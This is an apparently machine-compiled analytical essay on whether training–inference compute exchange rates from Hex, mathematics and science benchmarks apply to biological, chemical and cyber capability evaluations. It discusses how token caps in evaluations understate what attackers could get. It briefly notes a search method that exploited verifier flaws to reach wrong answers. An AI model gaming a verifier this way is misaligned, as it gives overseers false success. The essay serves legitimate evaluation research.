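# Do training–inference exchange rates measured on games and mathematics hold for biological, chemical and cyber tasks?

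## What an exchange rate is and what carrying it over assumes

A training–inference exchange rate describes how much extra computing, when someone uses an AI model, makes up for less computing when the developer built it. For a large language model, training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that the developer's chips perform to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference compute is the computing the finished model uses to work on a task. Researchers measure it in FLOP, money, or tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI, treats training as a fixed cost that produces weights anyone who holds them can copy, and inference as a cost that recurs with every use.

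Extra inference compute can improve a model's answers. The model can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. An agent, meaning a model that runs tools and reacts to their output, can keep exploring and fixing its mistakes. A smaller model that works for longer can therefore sometimes match a larger one that answers at once. On a graph of training compute against inference compute, an equal-performance curve connects all the combinations that earn the same score on a task. Both axes are logarithmic, because the gain in performance tends to depend on the factor by which compute increases, and they are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The exchange rate, $r$, is the number of OOMs of inference compute needed to replace one OOM of training compute while staying on the curve.

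*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates one such rate from published results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models with about $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 OOM, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is closer to 1.2 OOM. Either way, $r$ is a little above one. The estimate is rough because each point averages the ten best models in its group, regardless of developer or release date. The rate is also measured in tokens, and a larger model usually spends more FLOP on each token, so the same comparison in FLOP would give a lower $r$.

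The trade has limits at both ends. Ruiloba Portilla's curves are roughly L-shaped, so past some point more tokens stop helping a given model. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, most individual techniques can replace only 1 to 1.6 orders of magnitude of training compute. An exchange rate is therefore incomplete without the range over which it holds.

### Why evaluators want a rate

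Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, such as a cyberattack. They almost always use a smaller budget than a determined user could. Caps on tokens, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In one series of cyber tests, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without the cap they succeeded so often that AISI's measure of task length stopped working. AISI acknowledges that results under the cap understate what the models can do.

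An attacker does not need results to be comparable. When AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens, about 8% of its tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, and AISI estimates that a run at that limit costs about $10 on average. On its simulated networks, going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI notes that this required no particular technical skill from the operator. Ord (2025) adds in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a person who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information on chemical or biological weapons, does not have to pay for inference at commercial scale.

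An evaluator who can test at the attacker's budget doesn't need an exchange rate. But a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several repeats of each, and the evaluator has to guess the budget of an attacker who may be richer or may be working two years later, when tokens are cheaper. These difficulties explain the interest in a safety margin. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested one in its example protocol to cover dangerous capabilities that the developer or a malicious outsider might unlock after the test.

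Training compute is a natural unit for such a margin, because developers plan in terms of it and some legal thresholds refer to it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already used it to measure tools, prompting methods and other improvements made after training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the amount of additional training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* later applied this measure to models that reason at length before answering, and found the early ones worth about ten times the training compute on two mathematics benchmarks and GPQA. An exchange rate applies the same approach to an increase in inference budget alone. It would let an evaluator say that the tested model, if someone used it with twenty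 times the tokens, should perform like a model trained with a given multiple of its compute.

### Two slopes, of which one is usually missing

Write $P(T, I)$ for performance on a task with training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$, and let $t=\log_{10}T$ and $i=\log_{10}I$, so that one unit of either is one OOM. Along an equal-performance curve a small change in one has to offset a small change in the other:

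$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t}\,dt+\frac{\partial P}{\partial i}\,di=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=-\frac{di}{dt}=\frac{\partial P/\partial t}{\partial P/\partial i}$$

The exchange rate is the training slope (the gain in performance per order of magnitude of training compute) divided by the inference slope (the gain per order of magnitude of inference compute). It applies at one point on the curve and may change further along.

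The reciprocal of the exchange rate is more convenient for setting a safety margin. This training equivalent, $q=1/r$, is the number of OOMs of training compute that one extra OOM of inference compute is worth. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, gives $q=0.7$ as a rule of thumb, with a range of 0.5 to 1. If an evaluator tests at 2.5 million tokens and worries about a user with 50 million, the gap is a factor of 20, or 1.3 OOM. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.91 OOM of training compute, a factor of about 8, so a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP should be treated as if it had been trained with $8\times10^{25}$. The margin is very uncertain, because the factor runs from 4.5 to 20 as $q$ goes from 0.5 to 1.

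In the other direction, suppose a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP reaches a worrying score at 2.5 million tokens. With $q=0.7$, $r$ is about 1.43, so a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP would need about $10^{1.43} \approx 27$ times as many tokens, or roughly 67 million, to reach the same score. Both calculations assume that the rate is constant over the whole range. Forethought's essay extrapolates much further, using 4 OOM of extra inference to raise a $10^{24}$ FLOP model to the level of a $10^{27}$ FLOP one, but it warns that many techniques plateau before then.

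Most recent work on inference budgets holds the model fixed and raises the tokens, which measures only the inference slope. An exchange rate also requires the training slope for the same task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured inference slopes on seven benchmarks. Going from 1 to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, though the test used only 12 of the problems and results varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the gain was 11.9 points over nearly 2 OOM, or about 6 per OOM.

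Suppose scores on a set of cyber tasks rise 10 points per OOM of tokens. If an OOM of training compute also adds 10 points, $r$ is 1, and if it adds 30, $r$ is 3. The inference curve is the same in both cases. A high $q$ can likewise result from training helping very little, even if inference doesn't help a great deal.

The missing training slope is harder to measure because it requires models that differ in training compute and little else, whereas successive commercial models also differ in data, algorithms and fine-tuning. Epoch AI finds a gain of about 12 points on GPQA Diamond per tenfold increase in training compute above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but this estimate compares models of many kinds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of compute better by comparing models within families that share a training recipe. On the paper's common capability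 scale, the slopes for three generations of Meta's LLaMA models were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Any exchange rate with the training slope as its numerator would vary in proportion.

### The argument for borrowing

The second slope is rarely available for a hazardous domain, so it is tempting to borrow an exchange rate from another domain, such as the board game Hex, mathematics or science questions. There is a reasonable argument for doing so.

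Assume that training and inference compute both raise one general ability, $A(T,I)$. Each domain $d$ has a difficulty $D_d$ and a sensitivity $a_d$, which sets how sharply scores respond to ability. Performance is some rising function $f$ of the two, typically an S-shaped curve:

$$P_d(T,I)=f\big(a_d\,[A(T,I)-D_d]\big)$$

By the chain rule the two slopes are

$$\frac{\partial P_d}{\partial t}=f'(\cdot)\,a_d\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial t},\qquad \frac{\partial P_d}{\partial i}=f'(\cdot)\,a_d\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial i}$$

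and in their ratio everything particular to the domain disappears:

$$r_d=\frac{\partial A/\partial t}{\partial A/\partial i}$$

The sensitivity cancels directly, and the difficulty cancels because it appears only inside $f'(\cdot)$, which both slopes share. So if the assumption holds, an exchange rate measured on mathematics also applies to virology at the same mix of training and inference compute.

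This allows for more variety than one might expect. One domain can be far harder than another, or respond feebly to compute of either kind, and still have the same $r$. Uneven gains from inference are therefore no refutation in themselves. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models, the larger with nine times the training compute of the smaller. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger one gained about five times as much per extra token; on tau2-bench, where agents handle customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. That looks like trouble for a single ability, but an S-curve produces the same pattern. On a hard benchmark the small model is still on the flat foot of the curve, and on an easy one the large model has reached the flat top. (At either extreme both slopes are close to zero, and nobody can measure their ratio.)

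Ho and colleagues use this form for scores, with ability rising in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. They note that it is "of course not the case" that capability is a single number, but they assume so for simplicity, and the form fits fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Their formula does not include inference compute. Borrowing an exchange rate from another domain also requires putting $I$ inside $A$ alongside $T$. The evidence has to test this one-factor assumption, not just whether a general ability exists.

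### How the assumption can fail

The cancellation fails if either kind of compute helps some domains more than others. For example, a task might depend on stored facts with weight $w$ and on reasoning with weight $1-w$. Suppose an OOM of training compute raises both by one unit, while an OOM of inference compute raises only reasoning by one unit, because thinking for longer does not add missing facts to the model's parameters. Then $r=1/(1-w)$. The rate is 1 for pure reasoning, 2 for an even mix, and 10 for a task that is nine-tenths facts. An evaluator who applied the pure-reasoning rate to that last task would count 2 OOM of extra tokens as 2 OOM of training compute, when they are equivalent to only 0.2 OOM.

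That mistake errs towards caution, but the opposite mistake is also possible. If additional training compute goes mostly into mathematics and code, it will raise scores there faster than in biology, while longer thinking might help both about equally. The true $r$ for biology would then be lower than the one for mathematics, and a margin borrowed from mathematics would be too small.

A subtler failure can occur even with a single ability, when inference compute takes the form of repeated attempts. In the framework of Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, a model's ability rises with the logarithm of training compute, at some slope $s$, and its chance $p$ of solving a question in one attempt depends on ability, difficulty and sensitivity much as above. Further attempts leave the ability where it was. They raise coverage, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts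 is right, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. Taking the two slopes of that expression gives

$$r=\frac{s\,a_d\,p}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

which for hard questions, where $p$ is small, is close to $s\,a_d$. Difficulty has dropped out but sensitivity has not. A domain whose questions separate strong models from weak ones twice as sharply would have twice the exchange rate. Truong and colleagues are themselves careful about transfer: they carry an ability estimate from one benchmark to another only where the two set out to measure the same thing.

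Benchmark correlations support a strong common factor in models' capabilities, but they don't test whether an exchange rate carries over from one domain to another. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within categories. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in frontier models' scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a second, borderline component, which roughly combines strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. These comparisons are across models, so they show that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. The results would look much the same if extra tokens helped mathematics enormously and chemistry not at all.

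A better test varies the thinking budget as well. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) fitted one ability scale to 52 combinations of model and thinking level on 820 problems. In several model families, ability was 0.6 to 0.9 units higher at the highest thinking level than at the lowest, on a leaderboard about 3 units wide. Ability on any one category of problem was typically within a few tenths of a unit of overall ability, which Patel et al. interpret as a sign of shared ability. That is close agreement for ranking models but rather loose for an exchange rate, because a few tenths of a unit is a sizeable part of the gain from thinking longer. The problems also avoid specialist knowledge by design, so the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting the failure that matters most for biology and chemistry.

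McFadyen and colleagues report one result that looks more like a case where the exchange rate does not carry over. On HealthBench, where graders score answers to medical questions against physicians' criteria, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points, yet newer generations of models succeeded on somewhat more of the tasks. If training compute caused that improvement, $r$ is far higher for these questions than for mathematics. But the newer models also differ from the older ones in many other ways, and the study did not separate the effects of these differences from that of training compute.

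## Reading the published rates from Hex, mathematics and science questions

The rates an evaluator could borrow come from a handful of studies that use inference compute in different ways. In a board game, it is used to search through possible moves, while language models use it for repeated attempts or longer reasoning. Most of the headline rates fall between 1 and 2 OOM of inference compute per OOM of training compute, but they are not repeated measurements of one quantity, because the studies also differ in their units, the range they cover and what they hold fixed. Part of the agreement disappears when the rates are compared like for like.

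### A nearly constant rate in Hex

Later estimates trace back to Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which studied the game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, an AlphaZero agent also builds a tree of possible continuations and runs the network on each position, or node, that it adds. Inference compute therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes. With a single node, the agent plays the network's first guess. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was close to the opposite extreme, since it used handcrafted rules instead of a trained network and searched more than a hundred million positions per second.

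Jones measured playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences have a meaning. A player who is $\Delta$ points ahead of an opponent has an expected score per game of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The scale has no top of its own, but the game supplies one. Hex games cannot end in a draw and computers have solved the 9×9 board, so perfect play exists there and no agent can do better. As agents approach it, extra compute of either kind gains them less and less, and at the limit the exchange rate is zero divided by zero.

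Below that ceiling, on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes, each tenfold increase in training compute consistently replaced about a fifteenfold increase in inference compute. That gives $r=\log_{10}15\approx1.18$, or a training equivalent $q$ of 0.85. The trade stops at a single node, where there is no search left to remove. The range from 1 to 512 nodes spans 2.7 OOM of inference compute, so at this rate replacing all of it takes about 2.3 OOM of training compute, a factor of 200.

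A few seconds of search can stand in for a long training run because the search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's judgement of every position it might meet. The rate also compares the factors by which training and inference compute change, so it doesn't depend on how many games the agent goes on to play.

The Hex rate is the cleanest of the published rates. Jones's agents form a model ladder, a set of models built the same way with different, known amounts of training compute, so the training slope is actually measured. Hex also suits search unusually well, since the agent knows the rules exactly and can simulate any continuation without error. Jones's main result predicts performance on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones, but the exchange rate comes from the 9×9 board alone, so it provides little evidence about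 whether a rate holds even from one board size to another.

Ord's *How well does RL scale* (2025) rounds Jones's rate up. It attributes to both Jones and Epoch AI the finding that roughly 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the training compute, which makes $r$ 1.5. At Jones's own rate, the inference factor would be $15^2=225$ and $r$ would be about 1.18. A higher $r$ makes the safety margin smaller. For the user in the earlier example, who has twenty times the evaluator's tokens, the margin is about 7 times the training compute at $r=1.5$ and nearly 13 times at $r=1.18$.

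The same essay estimates that compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success, must increase tenfold to match a threefold increase in inference compute. That is an $r$ of about 0.5. If the estimate is right, the effect of an OOM of training compute depends on the stage of training, and a rate measured on models that differ in pretraining (the first and usually longest stage, on large amounts of text) should not be applied to models that differ in reinforcement learning.

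### How far each technique can go

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, surveys five ways to trade compute between training and inference. Two change the model, either by training a smaller one on more data or by pruning, which deletes parameters from a trained model. The other three are tree search, repeated sampling, and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

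For each technique they looked for the span of efficient exchange, the part of the equal-performance curve where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. On logarithmic axes that presumably means an $r$ between one sixth and six. Where a span ends therefore depends partly on the choice of cutoff. Just inside the limit, saving 0.1 orders of magnitude of training compute can require almost 0.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute, and just outside it more inference still helps somewhat. The marginal rate changes along the curve, so a single rate for the whole span is an average.

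Epoch AI reproduces the spans in its article on allocating compute. Tree search can replace up to 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute with 1.6 OOM of inference compute, for an average $r$ of 1. This range is shorter than the 2.3 OOM implied by Jones's figures, and it suddenly shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect performance. Pruning has a span of about 1 OOM in both training and inference compute. Training a smaller model for longer uses up to 1.2 OOM more training compute and saves 0.7 OOM of inference compute, for an average $r$ of about 0.6.

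Repeated sampling has two entries. Where checking an answer takes a lot of work, 1.45 OOM of extra inference compute replaces 1 OOM of training compute. Where checking takes little work, 6 OOM replaces 3. The second rate is worse, at 2 OOM of inference compute per OOM of training compute against 1.45, but the trade replaces three times as many OOM of training compute. Easy checking is what allows a much weaker model to catch up at all, so comparing only the rates would wrongly suggest that it makes inference compute less valuable.

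The expensive case matches Villalobos and Atkinson's example from programming. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, writes many candidate programs and submits a few. They estimate that a system with a tenth of the training compute could match it by using about 1.5 OOM more compute for sampling. Like Jones's figure, this one describes a trade at equal performance, but it is a little higher.

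"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" gives no general exchange rate, because techniques and domains vary too much. As a rule of thumb, a technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Combining techniques might save only two to three orders of magnitude, since techniques that work in similar ways interfere with one another. Epoch AI later simplified the rule to one order of magnitude for one, but warned that the trade eventually stops working.

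The survey's entry for chain of thought is blank. In 2023 a model either wrote out its reasoning or didn't, with no way to adjust how much, so Villalobos and Atkinson could not measure a span. This gap matters more now that longer reasoning is one of the main ways to spend inference compute. An attacker with a finished model can use only two of the other techniques, search and sampling, because the developer decides the model's size and pruning saves inference compute instead of spending it.

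### Why heavy use changes the answer in mathematics

An exchange rate expressed in factors doesn't show how much more compute training takes than a single answer. Villalobos and Atkinson put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP and a single run of the model, which produces one token, at $3\times10^{11}$ FLOP. If a developer trained it with a tenth of the compute and made up for the loss with 1.5 OOM more inference compute per answer, the $2.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP saved in training would equal the extra inference compute for about 30 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Beyond that number, the model with the smaller training run would use more compute in total.

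Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) based their comparison on this total in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. The model used inference compute either to revise its answers in sequence or to search among candidate solutions with a verifier, a second model trained to score each step. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times the parameters and gave a single answer to each problem.

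Let $N$ be the number of parameters of the smaller model, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ the tokens in its training data and $D_{\text{inference}}$ all the tokens it will generate in use if it answers each question once. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because the backward pass that adjusts the weights costs twice as much as the forward pass. The two budgets are then

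$$X=6ND_{\text{pretrain}},\qquad Y=2ND_{\text{inference}}$$

A model with $M$ times the parameters and the same data costs $M$ times as much to train and $M$ times as much per token to run, so its total is $M(X+Y)$. To find the factor $k$ by which the smaller model can increase its inference for the same total, set

$$6ND_{\text{pretrain}}+k\cdot2ND_{\text{inference}}=M\left(6ND_{\text{pretrain}}+2ND_{\text{inference}}\right)$$

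and divide by $2ND_{\text{inference}}$:

$$k=M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1)$$

The first term reflects that each token from the larger model takes $M$ times as much compute. The second spreads the training compute saved over all the tokens the model will ever generate, so it depends on the load $R=D_{\text{inference}}/D_{\text{pretrain}}$. Snell and colleagues compared three loads. With $M=14$, a light load of $R=0.16$ gives the smaller model about 258 times its original inference compute. The factor is 63 at $R=0.79$ and 16 at $R=22$. These factors correspond almost exactly to 256, 64 and 16 attempts per problem.

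Extra inference compute was often the better use of compute under a light load, while more pretraining usually worked better under a heavy one, except on easy questions. The load changed the total compute but not how the models behaved. Epoch AI's article on allocating compute helps to explain the reversal. Total compute for a given performance is lowest when training compute is $r$ times inference compute. If $r$ is 1 in FLOP, the two should be equal, which means $R=3$ in Snell's notation. Loads of 0.16 and 0.79 are below that point, which leaves room for more inference compute, and a load of 22 is well above it.

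So $k$ is a budget, not an exchange rate. It measures how much inference compute the smaller model can use before its total compute exceeds the larger model's, and unlike Jones's 15, it depends on expected use. A developer planning a product needs this budget. An attacker who has obtained a finished model doesn't have to train it and may have only a few tasks in mind, in which case $R$ is tiny and $k$ runs into the millions. An evaluator wants to know the number of attempts, $k^*$, that the smaller model needs to perform as well as the larger one.

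### How the rate changes with difficulty

Snell and colleagues did not publish $k^*$, but their results put rough limits on it. They sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 single attempts. On the easy problems, revising answers was still the better choice under the heaviest load, so 16 attempts were enough to outperform a model 14 times larger. On the hardest group, no method made much progress and the larger model was generally the better choice. This suggests that the smaller model would need more than 258 attempts, if any number would be enough.

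Fourteen times the training compute is 1.15 orders of magnitude. If all answers are about equally long, the exchange rate in tokens is $\log k^*/\log14$. For the same model and benchmark, this rate is below 1.05 on the easy questions and above 2.1 on the hardest.

That is hard to reconcile with the one-factor assumption, under which difficulty cancels. If 16 attempts raised the smaller model's general ability to that of the larger one, the two would perform equally well on both easy and hard problems, but the smaller model does better on one group and worse on the other. Part of the explanation may be the effect of repeated attempts described earlier, where $r$ is proportional to $p/(-\ln(1-p))$ for a model that solves a question with probability $p$. At $p=0.8$ this expression is half its value for very hard questions, which is enough to produce a twofold difference in the rate. Whatever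 the cause, the rate for mathematics depends on the difficulty of the questions, so anyone applying it to another subject needs to specify that difficulty first.

The rate also depends on the inference method. Sequential revision worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revision and fresh attempts. By choosing the best strategy for each difficulty level, Snell and colleagues used as little as a quarter of the inference compute to match the standard method of sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. A factor of four is 0.6 OOM, which changes $r$ by about 0.5 over a training gap of 1.15 OOM. An attacker with a better method would therefore face a lower rate than an evaluator measured with a basic method.

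More inference compute did not always help. On the easiest problems, one search method got worse as its budget grew because it found answers that exploited flaws in the verifier. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so it also needed a way to choose among its attempts.

Some choices in the experiment favour inference. Snell and colleagues picked MATH because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge and only has to reason with it. They gave the smaller model special training in revising and checking answers, and gave the larger model no additional inference compute. They also used the correct answers to sort problems by difficulty, and left the compute for the 2,048 attempts this required out of the budget. A less favourable set-up would probably have given a higher $r$.

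### Tokens, FLOP and money

Jones counts FLOP, whereas the limits just derived from the mathematics results count tokens. The two agree as long as the model stays the same, since twenty times the tokens then cost twenty times the FLOP. An exchange rate, however, compares models of different training compute, and these usually differ in size. If parameters grow by $s$ OOM for every OOM of training compute, and the cost of a token is proportional to the number of parameters, then

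$$r_{\text{FLOP}}=r_{\text{tokens}}-s$$

In the comparison by Snell and colleagues, all the extra training compute went into parameters, so $s=1$. The rate for easy questions falls from 1.05 in tokens to 0.05 in FLOP, and the rate for the hardest from 2.1 to 1.1. A rate near zero means that the smaller model matches the larger one with almost no extra compute per question. The larger model uses 14 times as much compute per token, so 14 short attempts by the smaller model use as much compute as one by the larger. If $k^*$ had been below 14, the smaller model would have needed less compute for both training and inference, and there would have been no trade-off between the two.

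Developers more typically build models with other values of $s$. The Chinchilla rule, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget, increases parameters and data in equal proportion, so $s=0.5$. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to choose a lower $s$. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included inference in the calculation and found that with about a billion expected requests, it is better to train a smaller model on more data. Developers appear to have moved in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have shrunk relative to the Chinchilla optimum by a factor of about 0.58 per year. If all the additional compute goes into data, $s$ is zero and the two rates are equal.

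Measuring the exchange rate in dollars adds further complications. The cost of a task covers the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, which matters for an agent that rereads a long history at every step. Prices also change quickly, so a rate in dollars would be nearly useless without a date. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, though this includes the arrival of better models and so is not the price trend of any particular one.

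### Science questions

The GPQA Diamond estimate shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Ruiloba Portilla gives two token counts for a score of 70%, 1.6 million and 111,300, which are 1.16 orders of magnitude apart. These appear to be totals for a complete run of the benchmark, which would be about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question, given 198 questions and one attempt at each.

In tokens, then, $r$ is 1.16, almost the same as Jones's 1.18. But Jones's rate is in FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla's post doesn't give the sizes of the models behind the estimate, so a conversion needs an assumption:

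| How the extra training compute was spent | $s$ | $r$ in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All on data, with no change in size | 0 | 1.16 |
| On parameters and data equally | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| All on parameters | 1 | 0.16 |

Only the first assumption preserves the agreement with Hex. An evaluator who picks the wrong row can get a very different margin. For a user with twenty times the tokens, the rate of 1.16 gives a margin of 13 times the training compute, and the rate of 0.66 gives 95 times. Both can be correct because the first rate compares the tested model with a larger one given the original number of tokens, while the second gives the larger model the original number of FLOP, which allows it fewer tokens. Evaluators who cap tokens, as AISI does, need the rate in tokens.

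The estimate has a more basic weakness than its units, which is that nobody controlled how many tokens each model used. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows ordinary models up to 16,384 output tokens and reasoning models the maximum their developers permit. Within those limits, the number of tokens a model uses depends on how its developer trained it. A model that uses 8,100 tokens on a question, unlike one that uses 560, has probably been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Different points on Ruiloba Portilla's curve are therefore different models, and some of the apparent gain from inference compute may come from that training. If so, a user who only raised the token budget of the 560-token model would gain less than the curve suggests, and the true $r$ for that user would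 be higher.

The differences in training compute are also uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla sorts the models into bands half an OOM wide, so the average models in two bands nominally 1 OOM apart might differ by somewhat more or less. A real gap of 0.8 OOM would raise $r$ from 1.16 to 1.45, and one of 1.2 OOM would lower it to 0.96. Training compute for most closed models is also an outside estimate, with errors that Ruiloba Portilla considers large enough to affect the rate. A second benchmark in the same post, on reasoning over long documents, gives a consistent rate of roughly 1 OOM of tokens per OOM of training. Neither benchmark's rate covers repeated attempts, because the data do not include them.

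The score of 70% is also far below current performance. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists experts with doctorates at 65% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3%. The company removed the benchmark from its main index in September 2026. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for either training or inference compute to improve them, so GPQA can no longer provide a rate for the models evaluators now have to assess.

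### Two models from one developer

The same post's comparison of two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, is better controlled. OpenAI released them on the same day, and their training compute differs by 0.95 OOM. Both have low and high reasoning effort settings, so Ruiloba Portilla could vary inference compute without changing the model. Each benchmark has four scores, one for each combination of model and effort. The difference between the models, divided by 0.95, is a training slope, and the difference between the effort settings, divided by the OOMs of extra tokens, is an inference slope. These two slopes are almost exactly what an exchange rate requires. The unit problem is also manageable, because the smaller model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and the larger uses only 5.1 billion, so $s$ is about 0.16.

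The post charts only the ratio of the larger model's inference slope to the smaller model's, which was 5.15 on SciCode and below one on tau2-bench. For any given training slope, $r$ on SciCode would then be about five times as high for the smaller model as for the larger. Each slope is calculated from only two scores, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a difference that large would be hard to reconcile with a constant rate like the one Jones found.

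The slopes suggest that inference substitutes for training less effectively on harder and longer tasks. Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite, noting that larger models gain more per token on these tasks. But extra tokens can substitute for training only if they help the less-trained model, and on the harder benchmarks that model gained least. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. For an evaluator, this is mildly reassuring about small models on hard tasks, but less so about the largest models, which appear to gain most from extra tokens on such tasks.

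The rates and their conditions are listed below. The MATH rates are limits inferred from the published comparisons, and the conversions to FLOP use the values of $s$ given above.

| Source and task | What the extra inference pays for | $r$ | Range | What ends the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex on a 9×9 board | Larger search tree | 1.18 (FLOP) | 1 to 512 nodes | A single node at one end, perfect play at the other |
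| Villalobos and Atkinson, programming contests | More candidate programs | About 1.5 (FLOP) | About 1 OOM of training | Cost of telling good programs from bad |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, tasks with cheap checking | More attempts | About 2 on average (FLOP) | Up to 3 OOM of training | Marginal rate worse than 6 to 1 |
| Snell and colleagues, easy MATH problems | Revised answers | Below 1.05 (tokens), below 0.05 (FLOP) | One step of 14× in training | Errors in choosing among answers |
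| Snell and colleagues, hardest MATH problems | Revision or search | Above 2.1 (tokens), above 1.1 (FLOP), if a trade exists | The same step | Almost no gain from more attempts |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond | Longer reasoning, across different models | 1.16 (tokens), 0.16 to 1.16 (FLOP) | One step of about 10×, at a score of 70% | Scores level off as tokens increase |
| Ruiloba Portilla, gpt-oss models | Higher reasoning effort | None given; inference slopes differ by up to 5.15× | One step of 9× in training | Varies by benchmark |

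## Checking whether wrong answers can be detected

Most of the published rates come from tasks where a machine can check an answer, or at least estimate whether it is right. Easy checking also tripled the range of repeated sampling in Villalobos and Atkinson's survey. Before applying a published rate to a hazardous task, an evaluator therefore needs to know how a user would detect a wrong answer.

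### Coverage and selection

A verifier is anything that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It can be a proof checker, a captured flag in a security exercise, an expert with a marking scheme, another language model acting as a judge, or a unit test, which runs code and compares the output with the expected one.

Coverage is the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^n$, which can rise quickly. At $p=0.05$, coverage is 40% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Coverage of a whole benchmark grows more slowly because its tasks differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard.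 The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

An evaluator who has recorded $N$ attempts at a task, $c$ of them right, can estimate coverage at any smaller number $k$ from the chance that a random $k$ of them include a right one:

$$\text{coverage at }k = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Putting $c/N$ into the simpler formula would give too low a figure on average.

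Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, helps a user only if they can pick out the right attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage and selection separately, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result, 250 attempts raised an open model's success rate from 15.9% to 56%, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. On MATH, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) had to choose one answer, the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

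Over those 2 OOM of inference compute, coverage rose by 15.5 points and the accuracy of the chosen answer by 0.9. For a given training slope, the exchange rate would be 17 times as high for a user who has to choose as for one with a perfect verifier. (The training slope probably differs between the two measures as well, so 17 is only a rough guide.)

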